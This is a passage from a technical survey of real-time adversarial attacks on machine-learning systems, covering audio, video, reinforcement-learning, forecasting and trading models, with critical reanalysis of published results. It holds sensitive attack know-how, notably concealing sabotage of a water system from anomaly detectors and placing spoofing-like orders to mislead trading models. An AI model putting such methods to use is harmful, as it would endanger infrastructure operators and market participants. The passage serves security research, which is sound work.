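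Perturbations for neural networks can be just as specific to the window. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* uses this to detect attacks on energy forecasters that accept inputs of different lengths. In the simplest version, the detector splits the series into odd-numbered and even-numbered readings and makes a forecast from each half. The two forecasts usually agree on clean data, but a perturbation computed for the full series doesn't transfer reliably to the halves, so the forecasts diverge.

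### Training for every alignment

An attacker who can't control the alignment can include it in the optimisation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, compute a short sound δ that should make a model output a chosen label y\* wherever the sound falls in the recording:

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;\tau\sim U(0,\,n-l)}\Big[L\big(f(x+\operatorname{shift}(\delta,\tau)),\,y^*\big)+\alpha\|\delta\|_2\Big].$$

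The recording x has n samples and comes from a collection μ. The sound has l samples. The shift τ is equally likely to take any value that keeps the sound inside the recording, and α sets the penalty for loudness. At each step, the attacker places the current sound at a random position in a training recording, computes the gradient and adjusts the sound. Because the attacker averages over x and τ, they don't need to know the exact recording or when the sound will start within it.

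Li, Wu and colleagues used half-second sounds to attack a speaker recogniser and TensorFlow's ten-command recogniser, the kind of target that Gong and colleagues attacked. They tested every possible delay in steps of a millisecond. On the command recogniser, the sounds produced the chosen label in 96.8% of 900,000 test cases, and in 86.1% of cases for the worst pair of commands. The average success rate on the speaker recogniser was 96.9%. Versions of the sounds that allowed for echoes and equipment succeeded 89.9% of the time on commands played through loudspeakers in an office and a flat. When four volunteers spoke live, the attack failed in three of 240 attempts.

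These rates are much higher than the 43.5% that Gong and colleagues' real-time attacker reached, even though that attacker would accept any wrong label. The comparison doesn't show that prediction is useless, because Li, Wu and colleagues had the model's gradients and their sound covered half of each one-second command, whereas Gong and colleagues' bursts covered 5%.

Their sounds are also less universal than the term suggests. The researchers computed a separate sound for each pair of actual and desired labels, 90 for each model, and trained each one only on recordings of the actual command or speaker. An attacker who plays the sound for turning "stop" into "go" is therefore assuming that the victim is about to say "stop". An attacker who doesn't know which command is coming would need a sound trained on all ten, and the 96.8% doesn't measure how well that would work.

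Timing still matters because the objective covers only positions where the whole sound falls inside the recording. For a half-second sound and a one-second command, the sound must start within the first half second. An attacker who repeats the sound without regard to when the person speaks would have to play it continuously to guarantee this. In tests of different lengths, sounds longer than 0.2 seconds succeeded over 90% of the time. A sound just over that length could start anywhere in about the first 0.8 seconds, which leaves room for pauses between repetitions. GhostPrefix avoids overlap by playing its sound before the speech.

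### Unknown boundaries in video

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) studies an attack on a model that labels actions in a video stream from 16-frame clips. (The security conference NDSS published it in 2019 as *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*.) The attacker can add perturbations to the stream and knows the model's weights, training data, clip length and the number of frames between clips. Even so, they can't know which frame a clip starts on, because that depends on when the system started recording.

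The researchers computed BIM perturbations for the same frame at different positions in a clip. The perturbations for the frame in fifth and ninth place had a correlation of only 0.39, so knowing the frame's content was not enough to determine the best change to it.

Their attacker also wants to hide one kind of action, such as shoplifting, without disturbing the labels of other actions. An ordinary universal perturbation can't do this. On a set of YouTube clips, it made the model mislabel 84.0% of clips of people applying lipstick, but only 45.2% of the other clips kept their correct labels. The researchers therefore trained a generator with one loss term that rewards mistakes on the chosen action and another that penalises mistakes on all the others. On aligned clips, this made the model mislabel 84.5% of the lipstick clips, while 88.0% of the others kept their correct labels.

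In the last step, the researchers made the perturbation work for every alignment by rotating its 16 frames during training, moving frames from one end of the sequence to the other. The table gives the percentage of clips of the chosen action that the model mislabelled, averaged over all alignments.

| Action to hide | Trained for one alignment | Trained for all alignments |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | 68.3 | 84.0 |
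| Sliding a hand to the right | 52.4 | 85.1 |
| Shaking a hand | 57.8 | 79.0 |

For the lipstick class, not knowing the alignment lowered the attack's success rate only from 84.5% to 84.0%. It weakened the attack on the quadratic forecaster much more, because that model's weights on neighbouring values nearly cancel when the attacker changes all of those values equally. An action classifier can still be vulnerable to a pattern that stays the same over time.

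Li, Song and colleagues tested such a pattern by adding identical noise to every frame, so alignment didn't matter. The noise stopped the model from recognising the gesture in 84.6% of the clips of a hand sliding right, about as many as the rotating pattern did, but in only 70.9% of the clips of a shaking hand. They think the shaking gesture is harder to attack because the model relies more on changes over time to recognise it.

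### Policies that act on what they see

A universal perturbation can also help when the attack changes the later input. For example, a reinforcement-learning policy that plays a video game chooses each action from the last few frames. If a perturbation makes it move the wrong way, the next frames will differ from those in an undisturbed game. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, attacked such policies with perturbations computed before the game.

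The attacker watches one complete game, records the policy's inputs and copies its weights. The attacker keeps only the moments when the policy scores some actions much higher than others, because mistakes there are most likely to affect the result. An algorithm then goes through these moments repeatedly. Wherever the perturbation doesn't change the policy's action, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would, then reduces the total perturbation to fit the budget.

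The attacker can read the policy's memory of earlier frames but can't alter it. One of the three attacks therefore adds the same perturbation to every frame, so the perturbation stays valid as each frame moves from newest to oldest in the window. In three Atari games, the attacks reduced the policies' scores by up to 100% with an L∞ budget as small as 0.01.

Tekgul and colleagues stress that adding a prepared perturbation takes 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for earlier attacks. Both would be fast enough at 60 frames per second, where a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. The more important advantage is that the universal perturbation is prepared in advance, whereas one earlier method had to freeze the game while it computed a perturbation from the first frames.

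The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes universal perturbations as needing less computation but being less effective than perturbations made for each observation. The Atari results don't contradict this, because once a policy loses every point, a stronger attack can't lower its score further. The comparison therefore can't show how much more effective an input-specific attack would be.

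### Computing faster

*ROOM* combines preparation with computation on the current input. It treats the time available before and after an input arrives as two separate budgets. A universal attack does all its work beforehand, while ordinary PGD does everything afterwards. ROOM prepares a starting point so that PGD needs fewer steps:

1. Before the attack, the attacker takes images from one class and computes a perturbation that moves each of them towards a chosen wrong class.
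2. They measure how strongly each perturbation correlates with the others and keep the most typical one.
3. When a new image from the first class arrives, PGD starts from this perturbation and adapts it to the image until time runs out.

After ten steps of PGD, a classifier of handwritten digits was still 84.9% accurate when the attack began from a blank start, 47% from a random start, and 13.7% from ROOM's prepared starting point. After 40 steps, all three attacks left accuracy at 1.6% or less, so preparation mainly saved time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ROOM made the classifier mislabel 60% of images in five milliseconds each, while ordinary PGD needed about 0.7 seconds.

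ROOM still needs the model's gradients, the complete current image, and the image's class, which determines the starting perturbation to use. An attacker between a camera and a model could perhaps delay each frame by five milliseconds, but could not delay sound in a room. The paper tests only images and leaves audio to future work.

Faster computation might do little to improve attacks on speech, as Chiquier and colleagues' attack shows. Their network already finishes in 0.014 seconds, but they planned half a second ahead to leave time for recording and playback. A shorter delay would help. When they trained a network for no delay and played its noise late, the noise was less effective, even after they accounted for it covering less of the speech. The decline wasn't severe, though, and even with no delay, the attacker would still have to choose noise for words the speaker hasn't said yet.

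### When the correct answer lies in the future

A live attacker on a forecaster lacks the correct answer, because it is the future itself. The cost of not knowing it depends on how far the attack can move the forecast. Let e be the error of the clean forecast (forecast minus true value) and m the amount by which the attack moves the forecast. The squared error under attack is

$$\|e+m\|^2=\|e\|^2+2\,e\cdot m+\|m\|^2 .$$

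The true values affect only the middle term. An attacker who knows them can push the forecast further in the direction of its existing error, which makes this term positive. Without them, the attacker will sometimes push the forecast towards the truth. If the direction of the push is unrelated to the error, the middle term averages to zero and only ‖m‖² remains.

Take a forecast that is wrong by 4 units, so that its squared error is 16:

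| The attack moves the forecast by | Squared error if the attacker knows the true value | Average squared error if they guess the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 196 | 116 |

Measured by the increase in squared error, knowing the future makes the smaller attack nine times as damaging and the larger attack 1.8 times as damaging. Without this knowledge, the smaller attack does not change the absolute error on average, because the error is equally likely to rise to 5 or fall to 3.

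This matters for results such as those of Su and colleagues, whose attack used the true future values and raised the squared error on transformer data by 10.9%. If every forecast had an error of the same size, moving each one away from the true value by about 5.3% of its error would produce that increase. Moving them by the same amount in random directions would raise the squared error by only 0.3%. The actual loss of strength may be smaller, because real errors vary in size and an attacker without the true values could choose perturbations that move the forecast as far as possible in any direction. But a modest increase in error that depends on knowing the true future is weak evidence of what a live attacker could do.

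In earlier sections, the attacker replaced the true values with the model's own clean forecast, random noise or zero. An attacker who wants to steer the forecast, for example to make a trading system expect higher prices, doesn't need the true values, because the goal already determines which way to push the forecast.

An attacker could also train a predictive network like Chiquier and colleagues' on past series, where the later values are already known and can be used in the loss. During the attack, the network would receive only earlier measurements. It could then exploit the forecaster's regular mistakes, such as underestimating demand on cold mornings. If the attacker can't detect a pattern in the forecaster's errors, this training can't reveal which way to push the forecast, and the attacker can increase the error only through the ‖m‖² term.

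## How does an attacker with few attempts decide when to strike?

An attacker who fears detection may prefer to alter only a few inputs, and then has to choose them as they pass. Mladenovic and colleagues formalise this choice for an attacker who intercepts a stream of n items and may attack at most k of them. The attacker sees each item in full before deciding whether to attack it, and each decision is final. The usual limit on perturbation size applies to every attacked item.

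### From attacks to secretaries

Suppose the attacker always uses the same method, such as FGSM, to turn an item xᵢ into an altered item xᵢ′. The value of attacking it is the target model's loss on the altered item, and the attacker wants the highest total from at most k items:

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\;\sum_{i\in S}v_i,\qquad v_i=L\big(f(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

Since the method is fixed, the attacker decides only when to use it. This is the k-secretary problem, in which an employer interviews n candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants to hire the k with the highest total value.

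The competitive ratio compares a rule's total, averaged over all arrival orders, with the total of the k best items, which an offline attacker would pick. A rule with a ratio of C achieves at least that share for any set of values, provided the stream is long. With a single attempt, the attacker can reach a ratio of 1/e, or about 0.37, by letting the first 37% of the items pass and then taking the first one that beats them all. Albers and Ladewig (2020) note in *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem* that no rule does better on long streams.

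### The Virtual+ rule

Mladenovic and colleagues propose a rule for several attempts, Virtual+:

1. Let the first t items pass, score each one, and keep the k highest scores as a reference list.
2. Attack a later item if its score beats the lowest score on the list, and replace that lowest score with the new one.
3. Stop after k attacks.

For k = 2, the best t is about 38% of the stream, which is four items out of ten. Here is a run with made-up scores:

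| Item | Score | Decision | Reference list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3.1, 5.4, 2.0, 4.6 | Observe only | 5.4, 4.6 |
| 5 | 3.9 | Let pass | 5.4, 4.6 |
| 6 | 6.2 | Attack | 6.2, 5.4 |
| 7 | 5.0 | Let pass | 6.2, 5.4 |
| 8 | 7.5 | Attack | 7.5, 6.2 |
| 9 | 2.7 | No attempts left | 7.5, 6.2 |
| 10 | 8.3 | No attempts left | 7.5, 6.2 |

The attacker gets 6.2 + 7.5 = 13.7, or 87% of the best possible total of 15.8. Item 7 would have exceeded the threshold set by the original list, but the attack on item 6 had raised that threshold.

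Other orders turn out worse. Under this rule, the attacker lets the first four items pass, then strikes whenever a new item is among the two best so far, as long as an attempt remains. In a random order, item number i is among the two best so far with probability 2/i, regardless of how the earlier items were ordered. The two best items overall always qualify, so the attacker misses one of them only if it arrives during the first four items or after both attempts have been used. For positions 5 to 10, the chance that an attempt remains is 100%, 100%, 87%, 73%, 62% and 53%. Each of the two best items is equally likely to arrive at any of the ten positions, so the attacker catches each with a probability of 47.5%, averaged over all orders.

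On a long stream where the attacker observes a fraction α first, the same reasoning gives

$$C(\alpha)=\alpha\big(3(1-\alpha)+2\alpha\ln\alpha\big),$$

which peaks at 0.427 when α = 0.382. Mladenovic and colleagues prove lower bounds of 0.427, 0.457 and 0.4769 for k = 2, 3 and 4, the best for any rule with a single observation phase.

The improvement over earlier rules is small. Albers and Ladewig had reached 0.41 for k = 2 with a rule that compares every later item with one fixed score, and shown that an older algorithm reaches 0.4168. *Knapsack Secretary Through Boosting* (2022) cites a more complicated algorithm with about 0.492. For large k, Virtual+ is a poor choice in theory because its ratio approaches only 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as the attacker never attacks during the first 37% of the stream. Kleinberg's algorithm approaches 1, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√k.

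### Scoring with a surrogate

So far, we have assumed that the attacker knows the target's loss on an altered item before deciding whether to submit it. An attacker without access to the target can craft the attack on a surrogate and use the surrogate's loss as the score, hoping that the perturbation transfers to the target. These scores only estimate the target's loss, so the attacker may use an attempt on the wrong item.

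Mladenovic and colleagues bound the cost of these mistakes. Suppose that an item among the k best for the target is also among the surrogate's k best with probability at least γ. Then the ratio C_s that the attacker achieves with the surrogate satisfies

$$\gamma C\le C_s\le C .$$

With k = 2 and γ = 0.5, the attacker is still guaranteed about 21% of the optimum. In practice γ can be low. In tests on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the surrogate's top 1,000 contained about 324 of the target's top 1,000 with one attack method and 230 with another, compared with 100 for random selection. Even the higher overlap, 0.324, multiplied by a ratio of at most 0.63, guarantees at most about a fifth of the optimum.

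The attacker must craft a perturbation for every item, including those they let pass, because the score is the loss after the attack. Having few attempts therefore doesn't reduce the computation. If crafting a perturbation takes longer than the gap between items, the attacker can't follow the rule.

### How much selection helped

Mladenovic and colleagues tested the rules on image classifiers. For the smaller datasets, they used 1,000 random orderings of each test set. The attacker had a surrogate model but couldn't query the target. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with FGSM, where the attacker had 1,000 attempts in a stream of 10,000 images. The target was defended by adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data.

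| How the attacker chose | Attacks that succeeded | Share of the 1,000 best items chosen | Share of the best possible total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.5% | 10% | 19.7% |
| Virtual+ | 91.7% | 49% | 70.5% |
| Offline optimum | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |

Virtual+ found only half of the best items, yet almost all of its attacks succeeded. If 32.5% of random attacks succeed, about 3,250 of the 10,000 images are vulnerable, and the attacker needs only 1,000 of them. The competitive ratio therefore understates how well this kind of attack works. The ratio matters more when vulnerable items are scarce. On adversarially trained MNIST classifiers, where 2.1% of random FGSM attacks succeeded, Virtual+ had a success rate of 12.7% with 1,000 attempts, compared with 18.9% for the offline optimum. With ten attempts, the rates were 68.2% and 80.0%.

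Average robust accuracy can be misleading when the attacker chooses which inputs to attack. The CIFAR-10 model withstood two thirds of the attacks on randomly chosen inputs, but only 8% of those on inputs chosen with Virtual+.

However, part of this success may not have needed an attack. The test counts any wrong label after the attack, including on images the target would have mislabelled anyway, and such images tend to have a high loss. If the target mislabels 10% of clean images, the stream contains 1,000 of them, enough to use up the whole budget. To measure the perturbation's effect, an evaluator would have to subtract the target's errors on clean versions of the selected images.

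Selection also changed which attack and which model looked stronger. Against undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, 68.6% of random PGD attacks and 59.2% of random FGSM attacks succeeded. With Virtual+, FGSM succeeded more often than PGD, at 85.2% compared with 79.5%. Mladenovic and colleagues found that many PGD perturbations had a high loss on the surrogate but failed on the target, which made the surrogate's scores less useful. The undefended classifiers were easier to attack at random than the defended one, but harder to attack selectively with FGSM, because the scores separated successes from failures less clearly.

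The choice of rule mattered too. With the rule of Albers and Ladewig, only 48.6% of the 1,000 FGSM attacks on the defended CIFAR-10 model succeeded. No published settings existed for so many attempts, so the researchers chose them by search. The attacker observes the first 13% of the stream, then attacks any item that beats the 40th-best score observed. Only about 270 of the remaining 8,700 items are expected to beat that score, so the attacker has to spend over 700 attempts on other items.

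The results for undefended MNIST classifiers are unreliable. With PGD, random choice succeeded 67.2% of the time with 100 attempts and 67.9% with 1,000, while the "optimum", which should do at least as well as chance, succeeded only 49.8% and 49.6% of the time. The conference version by Mladenovic and colleagues has the same numbers. With FGSM, random choice succeeded 64.1% of the time with ten attempts and 45.7% with 1,000, although the number of attempts shouldn't affect its expected success rate. The researchers drew the surrogate and target at random from a collection of models, so the different figures may reflect different pairs. On the defended CIFAR-10 model, random FGSM attacks succeeded 31.9% to 32.6% of the time regardless of the number of attempts, so that comparison looks sound.

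### When the stream is a time series

The guarantee depends on random arrival order, which the experiments ensured by shuffling the images, but time series don't arrive in random order. If scores rise steadily from 1 to 10 over ten items, an attacker with two attempts strikes at items 5 and 6 and gets a total score of 11 out of a possible 19. If each score is double the one before, the attacker gets 6% of the optimum. If scores fall steadily, no later item outscores anything on the reference list, so the attacker never strikes. Without random order, no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the optimum on streams of every length.

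Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring measurements to resemble each other, makes high scores come in clusters, such as an evening peak in electricity demand. An attacker who starts by observing is then more likely to spend the whole peak doing so. If they only observe the first four of ten items, the chance that the two best both fall among those four is 13% in a random order, but 33% if the two best are always neighbours. When a peak comes later and builds up gradually, the attacker may use up their attempts before it reaches its highest point.

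Regular patterns can also help the attacker. The secretary problem assumes the attacker knows nothing about the values in advance and so must spend part of the stream learning what a good score looks like. An attacker who has watched a power grid for a month already knows this, and can set a threshold before the attack and wait for the evening. The competitive ratio for random order is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve on a real time series.

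The attacker must also know n, the number of items in the stream, to decide how long to observe. Mladenovic and colleagues argue that attackers can set n themselves by deciding how long to stay active, for example while a car passes a certain place. This works if the attacker controls when the opportunity ends. Overestimating n hurts the attacker much more than underestimating it. If the attacker plans for 20 items and the stream stops after ten, the chance of catching each of the two best items falls from 47.5% to 20%. If they plan for five and continue through all ten, it falls only to 41%.

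The experiments also use each image's correct label to compute the scores. An attacker on a live classifier could use the surrogate's predicted label instead, but would then score some items against the wrong answer. An attacker on a forecaster doesn't have the true future values, so they can score an item by how far the attack would move the forecast, but not by how much error it would add.

Unlike separate images, the windows of a time series overlap, so a budget of k measurements allows more damage than a budget of k windows. The values of neighbouring attacks also don't simply add up, because a second change may reinforce or cancel the first. An attacker who has to choose a perturbation before the input arrives, as in Gong and colleagues' attack on speech, has to predict the score instead of computing it.

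### Timed attacks on game-playing agents

Researchers had already studied the timing of attacks on reinforcement-learning agents. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, observed that in the video game Pong, a wrong move does little harm while the ball is far from the paddle. Their attacker strikes when the agent strongly prefers one action, which they measure as

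$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(s,a)-\min_a\pi(s,a),$$

where π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. If the agent would move up with probability 0.95 and down with probability 0.02, c is 0.93, and the attacker strikes if this reaches a chosen threshold. Across five Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the steps reduced the agents' total reward as much as attacking every step.

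The threshold controls the number of strikes only indirectly, and c describes only the current step. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the attacker instead looks ahead. It trains a model of the game, simulates every possible short sequence of wrong actions, and strikes if one of them leads to a state far enough from the one expected without an attack. The attack needed one strike in a driving simulator, where the attacker measured damage by the car's distance from the middle of the road, and two in Pong and Breakout.

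Mladenovic and colleagues object that these methods need white-box access and prior practice in the environment, while their own attacker sees each item only once. However, their attacker also prepares a surrogate in advance, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. Still, a predictive model is probably easier to build for a game, which has fixed rules, than for a market.

### INTARG and the width of the prediction interval

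*INTARG*, from April 2026, applies a threshold to forecasts of household electricity use. The attacker has white-box access to a neural network that predicts the next minute's value. Alongside each forecast, a second component gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Record the width of the interval at each step and keep a rolling history of recent widths.
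2. To attack about 10% of the steps, set the threshold at the width that only 10% of the recent ones exceed.
3. If the current width reaches the threshold, perturb the input with FGSM, BIM or NI-FGSM, a version of iterative FGSM with momentum. Otherwise, leave it alone.

Unlike Virtual+, this rule doesn't require the attacker to know the length of the stream, and its threshold adjusts when the data drift. But it limits the rate of attacks, not their total number. With a reading every minute, a 10% rate means about 144 attacks a day.

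The paper also calibrates the intervals so that they contain the true value as often as intended. This does not change when the attacker strikes, although the paper presents it as making the trigger more reliable. Calibration widens every interval by the same fixed amount, and the threshold rises by that amount too.

More seriously, the paper states that wider intervals indicate higher confidence, and describes the selected steps as those where the forecaster is most confident. A wide interval normally indicates lower confidence, as the paper itself implies when it explains that intervals widen in volatile periods. The attacker therefore strikes where the forecaster is least certain. Lin and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, strikes when the agent is confident, so their results don't support INTARG's trigger.

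Striking at uncertain moments could be a good tactic because a volatile period may coincide with a demand peak, when an error does more harm. But this timing makes the main result of *INTARG* hard to interpret. The paper reports errors up to 2.42 times those of a baseline attack that ignores the intervals and has a similar attack rate. It measures root mean squared error (RMSE) on only the attacked steps, and doesn't give the error on those steps without an attack. Since forecasts are usually worse in volatile periods, INTARG's steps may have had larger errors to begin with.

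The published figures let us estimate how much larger. The table shows the RMSE for 25 houses in Texas at three perturbation sizes, on data scaled to the range 0 to 1. The last column gives the RMSE at zero perturbation, estimated by extending a straight line through the three values.

| Attack and choice of steps | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | Estimate for ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, INTARG | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.257 | 0.22 |
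| FGSM, baseline | 0.098 | 0.130 | 0.161 | 0.07 |
| BIM, INTARG | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.289 | 0.22 |
| BIM, baseline | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.06 |
| NI-FGSM, INTARG | 0.242 | 0.269 | 0.290 | 0.22 |
| NI-FGSM, baseline | 0.104 | 0.141 | 0.179 | 0.07 |

All three lines for INTARG's steps extrapolate to a clean error of about 0.22, and those for the baseline's steps to 0.06 or 0.07. The clean error shouldn't depend on the attack method, so the lines should agree like this if the estimates are roughly right. The error on INTARG's steps would then be about three times the baseline's before any attack. With BIM at ε = 0.05, where the reported advantage is largest, the attack would have added about 0.02 to the error on INTARG's steps and 0.04 to the error on the baseline's.

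Three points are too few to show what happens below ε = 0.05, where the error might rise more steeply. But INTARG's advantage also shrinks as the perturbation grows, as it would if much of that advantage came from the clean error. For BIM on the Texas data, the advantage falls from 2.4 times to 1.6 times. On the other dataset, which comes from a single household, it falls from 2.17 times to 1.08 times.

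An evaluator could test this directly by applying the same perturbation to the 10% of steps with the widest intervals, the 10% with the narrowest and a random 10%, each time subtracting the clean error on the same steps. They could also report the error over the whole stream, much as Lin and colleagues compared total rewards. That would include any damage to later forecasts from altered values still in the window.

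## What can an attacker read and change in a deployed system, and who would notice?

The attackers described so far could usually read every measurement up to the present and change any that was still to come. In a plant with dozens of sensors, someone who taps the network may be able to read all of them but alter only the few that report through one compromised controller. A threat model therefore has to state read access and write access separately. Let R be the sensors the attacker can read and W those they can alter. With a delay of d, Gong and colleagues' timing constraint becomes

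$$r_{t,j}=\begin{cases} g_j\big(x^R_1,\dots,x^R_{t-d-1}\big) & \text{if } j\in W \text{ and } t>d+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where r_{t,j} is the change to sensor j at time t, and x^R_t contains the readings from R at that time. Like a shorter delay, extra access never hurts the attacker.

### Three positions

An attacker who intercepts the data sits between the sensors and the model, for example on a plant's network. They can set a value exactly, but they need to know how the system processes it afterwards, such as whether it rescales the value or merges it with data from other sources.

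An attacker can add a signal to the environment, such as noise played at a speech recogniser, and the target's own sensor will record it along with everything else. The attacker doesn't modify the data directly, but must know how the surroundings and the equipment will distort the signal.

A participant influences the data through ordinary actions that the system measures. For instance, anyone with an account can place an order on a stock exchange. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, note that honest traders, attackers and victims all receive the same market data. The participant doesn't have to worry about distortion, but must know the exchange's rules and predict how the market will respond.

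Attackers can have different kinds of access to the same target. The attacker in *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) manipulates the trading algorithms' input stream in real time, which requires access to the data feed. Goldblum and colleagues' attacker needs only a trading account and enough money.

### Hiding sabotage in a water system

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who is already sabotaging a water system and wants to hide it. Local controllers report sensor readings to a central system, where a neural network trained on normal operation tries to reproduce them. If xᵢ is the reading from sensor i and x̂ᵢ the network's reconstruction, the error over n sensors is

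$$E=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2 .$$

The detector raises an alarm when the average of E over recent time steps exceeds a threshold. The attacker must falsify readings so that E stays low while the plant operates abnormally.

Because E is an average of squared errors, falsifying a few sensors can be enough. Suppose four sensors have errors of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so E is 0.21. If the attacker falsifies the first reading so that its error drops to 0.1, E falls to 0.01, provided the other reconstructions don't change.

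Erba and colleagues compared three ways of hiding the sabotage. A replay attacker sends recorded readings from an earlier day. A white-box attacker knows the detector and its threshold, and repeatedly adjusts the readings with the largest errors. The third attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning. This attacker eavesdrops on normal operation and trains a separate network to make abnormal readings look normal, without ever querying the detector, because a query could set off the alarm.

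The table gives the detector's recall, which is the share of time steps during sabotage that it flags. BATADAL is a simulated network with 43 sensor variables. WADI is a physical test facility in Singapore, and the researchers used 82 of its sensor variables.

| Access | Method | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Read and write all sensors | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
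| | White-box search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| | Attacker's own network | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Read all, write one controller's sensors | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| | White-box search | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| | Attacker's own network | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Read and write one controller's sensors | Attacker's own network | 0.39 | 0.45 |

An attacker who can change every sensor reading does at least as well as a white-box attacker without knowing anything about the detector or computing anything. Knowledge of the detector becomes useful when the attacker can change fewer readings. On WADI, when the attacker could change only one controller's sensor readings, replay hid almost nothing, while the white-box search still cut recall to 0.12.

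Partial replay can make an attack easier to detect. When the researchers replayed fewer than 40 of BATADAL's 43 variables, the detector caught more of the sabotage than it did with no concealment, because the replayed readings contradicted the current ones. They conclude that replay fails when it covers less than 95% of the sensors, but their own results don't fully support this. Replaying only one controller's sensors lowered recall on BATADAL to 0.36, perhaps because those sensors remained consistent with one another.

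Losing read access hurt the performance of the attacker's own network relatively little. Erba and colleagues treat the white-box search as unaffected, but it calculates the detector's error from all the readings, so it can't run as described without them.

The attacker also needs little data about the plant. With 5% of the normal WADI data, about 16 hours, the attacker's network reduced recall to 0.24. With all the data, it reduced recall less, to 0.31, so differences of this size may just reflect variation between training runs.

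WADI supplies a reading every second. The trained network needed about 5 milliseconds per time step, while the white-box search averaged 0.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the search probably took longer than a second at some steps. In a live test at the facility, the detector caught four of five acts of sabotage when they were not concealed and none when either method concealed them. But this attacker could write to all the sensors, and the researchers simulated falsifying the readings. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the methods are fast enough than that an attacker with one compromised controller would succeed.

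### Placing orders to mislead a trading model

In Goldblum and colleagues' study, the attacker can influence a price predictor only by placing orders. The predictor reads the order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell, every hundredth of a second. It reduces each snapshot to a size-weighted average, in which pᵢ is a price on the list and sᵢ the number of shares on offer or wanted at that price:

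$$\text{SWA}=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

From one minute of these averages, it predicts whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

Suppose the book holds one order to buy 100 shares at $9.00 and one to sell 100 at $9.02. The average price per share is $9.01. An attacker who offers another 100 shares at $9.02 raises it to about $9.013 without trading anything. The attacker must hold $902 of stock to place the order, which stays in the book until someone accepts it, so one action changes many later measurements. The attacker can only choose whole numbers of shares, and the average always stays within the range of prices in the book.

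In the first test, the attacker had the model's gradients, the full minute of data and the correct answer. On Ford shares, one neural network's accuracy fell from 36.6% to 7.2%. The attacker's orders required about $24,000 on average and made up 0.4% of the shares in the order book. Random orders worth over $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Nvidia was much harder to attack, partly because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, so each added share was a coarser and more expensive change.

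The fall to 7.2% depends on the attacker knowing the future. Random guessing among three labels gives 33.3% accuracy, so the model was barely better than chance before the attack. An attacker who changed every prediction to one of the other two labels at random would make all the correct predictions wrong but correct half of the wrong ones, leaving accuracy at 31.7%.

Goldblum and colleagues themselves call the offline attack "entirely unrealistic" and test a more modest one. They use past data to compute a fixed sequence of orders meant to push the model towards a chosen prediction, then try it on later data and other models. A sequence computed on the neural network above changed 36% of that network's correct predictions of other labels to the chosen one. The same sequence changed 40% for a recurrent network and 12% for a linear model, though the attacker had used neither to compute it.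 The orders added only 0.8% to the size of the order book.

The test still gives the attacker some help. The sequence begins where the model's one-minute input begins, and a trader outside the victim's firm would have to guess that starting point. The simulation also keeps the attacker's orders in the recorded book until a trade occurs at their price, but the other traders in the recording can't react to them. In a live market, those traders might withdraw their own orders or trade against the attacker's, which would change the data the predictor receives.

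An attacker who places orders leaves evidence with the exchange. Some of the optimised orders resemble spoofing, in which traders fake supply or demand with orders they often intend to cancel. The United States banned spoofing in 2010. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that optimised orders may be harder to detect than handmade ones, but they didn't test this against market surveillance.

### Falsifying one satellite's share of the weather

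A national weather service depends on data that other countries collect. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) studies an attacker who controls one of roughly a hundred weather satellites and targets GenCast, Google's forecasting model. White-box access is realistic here because developers have published the weights of many leading weather models. Without the weights, the attacker would have to wait for the target's regular forecasts to see the result of each query, and at one forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 queries would take about 500 days.

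GenCast predicts the next state of the global atmosphere from the previous two, then uses its predictions to forecast further ahead. Each state is a grid of over five million values. Weather services compute the grid by combining observations with an earlier forecast, so one satellite can shift each value only slightly. To reflect this, Imgrund and colleagues require the added noise to average zero for each variable and limit it to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the ordinary error in the grid. Their experiments therefore limit the amount of noise across the grid rather than the number of altered values, although the abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements.

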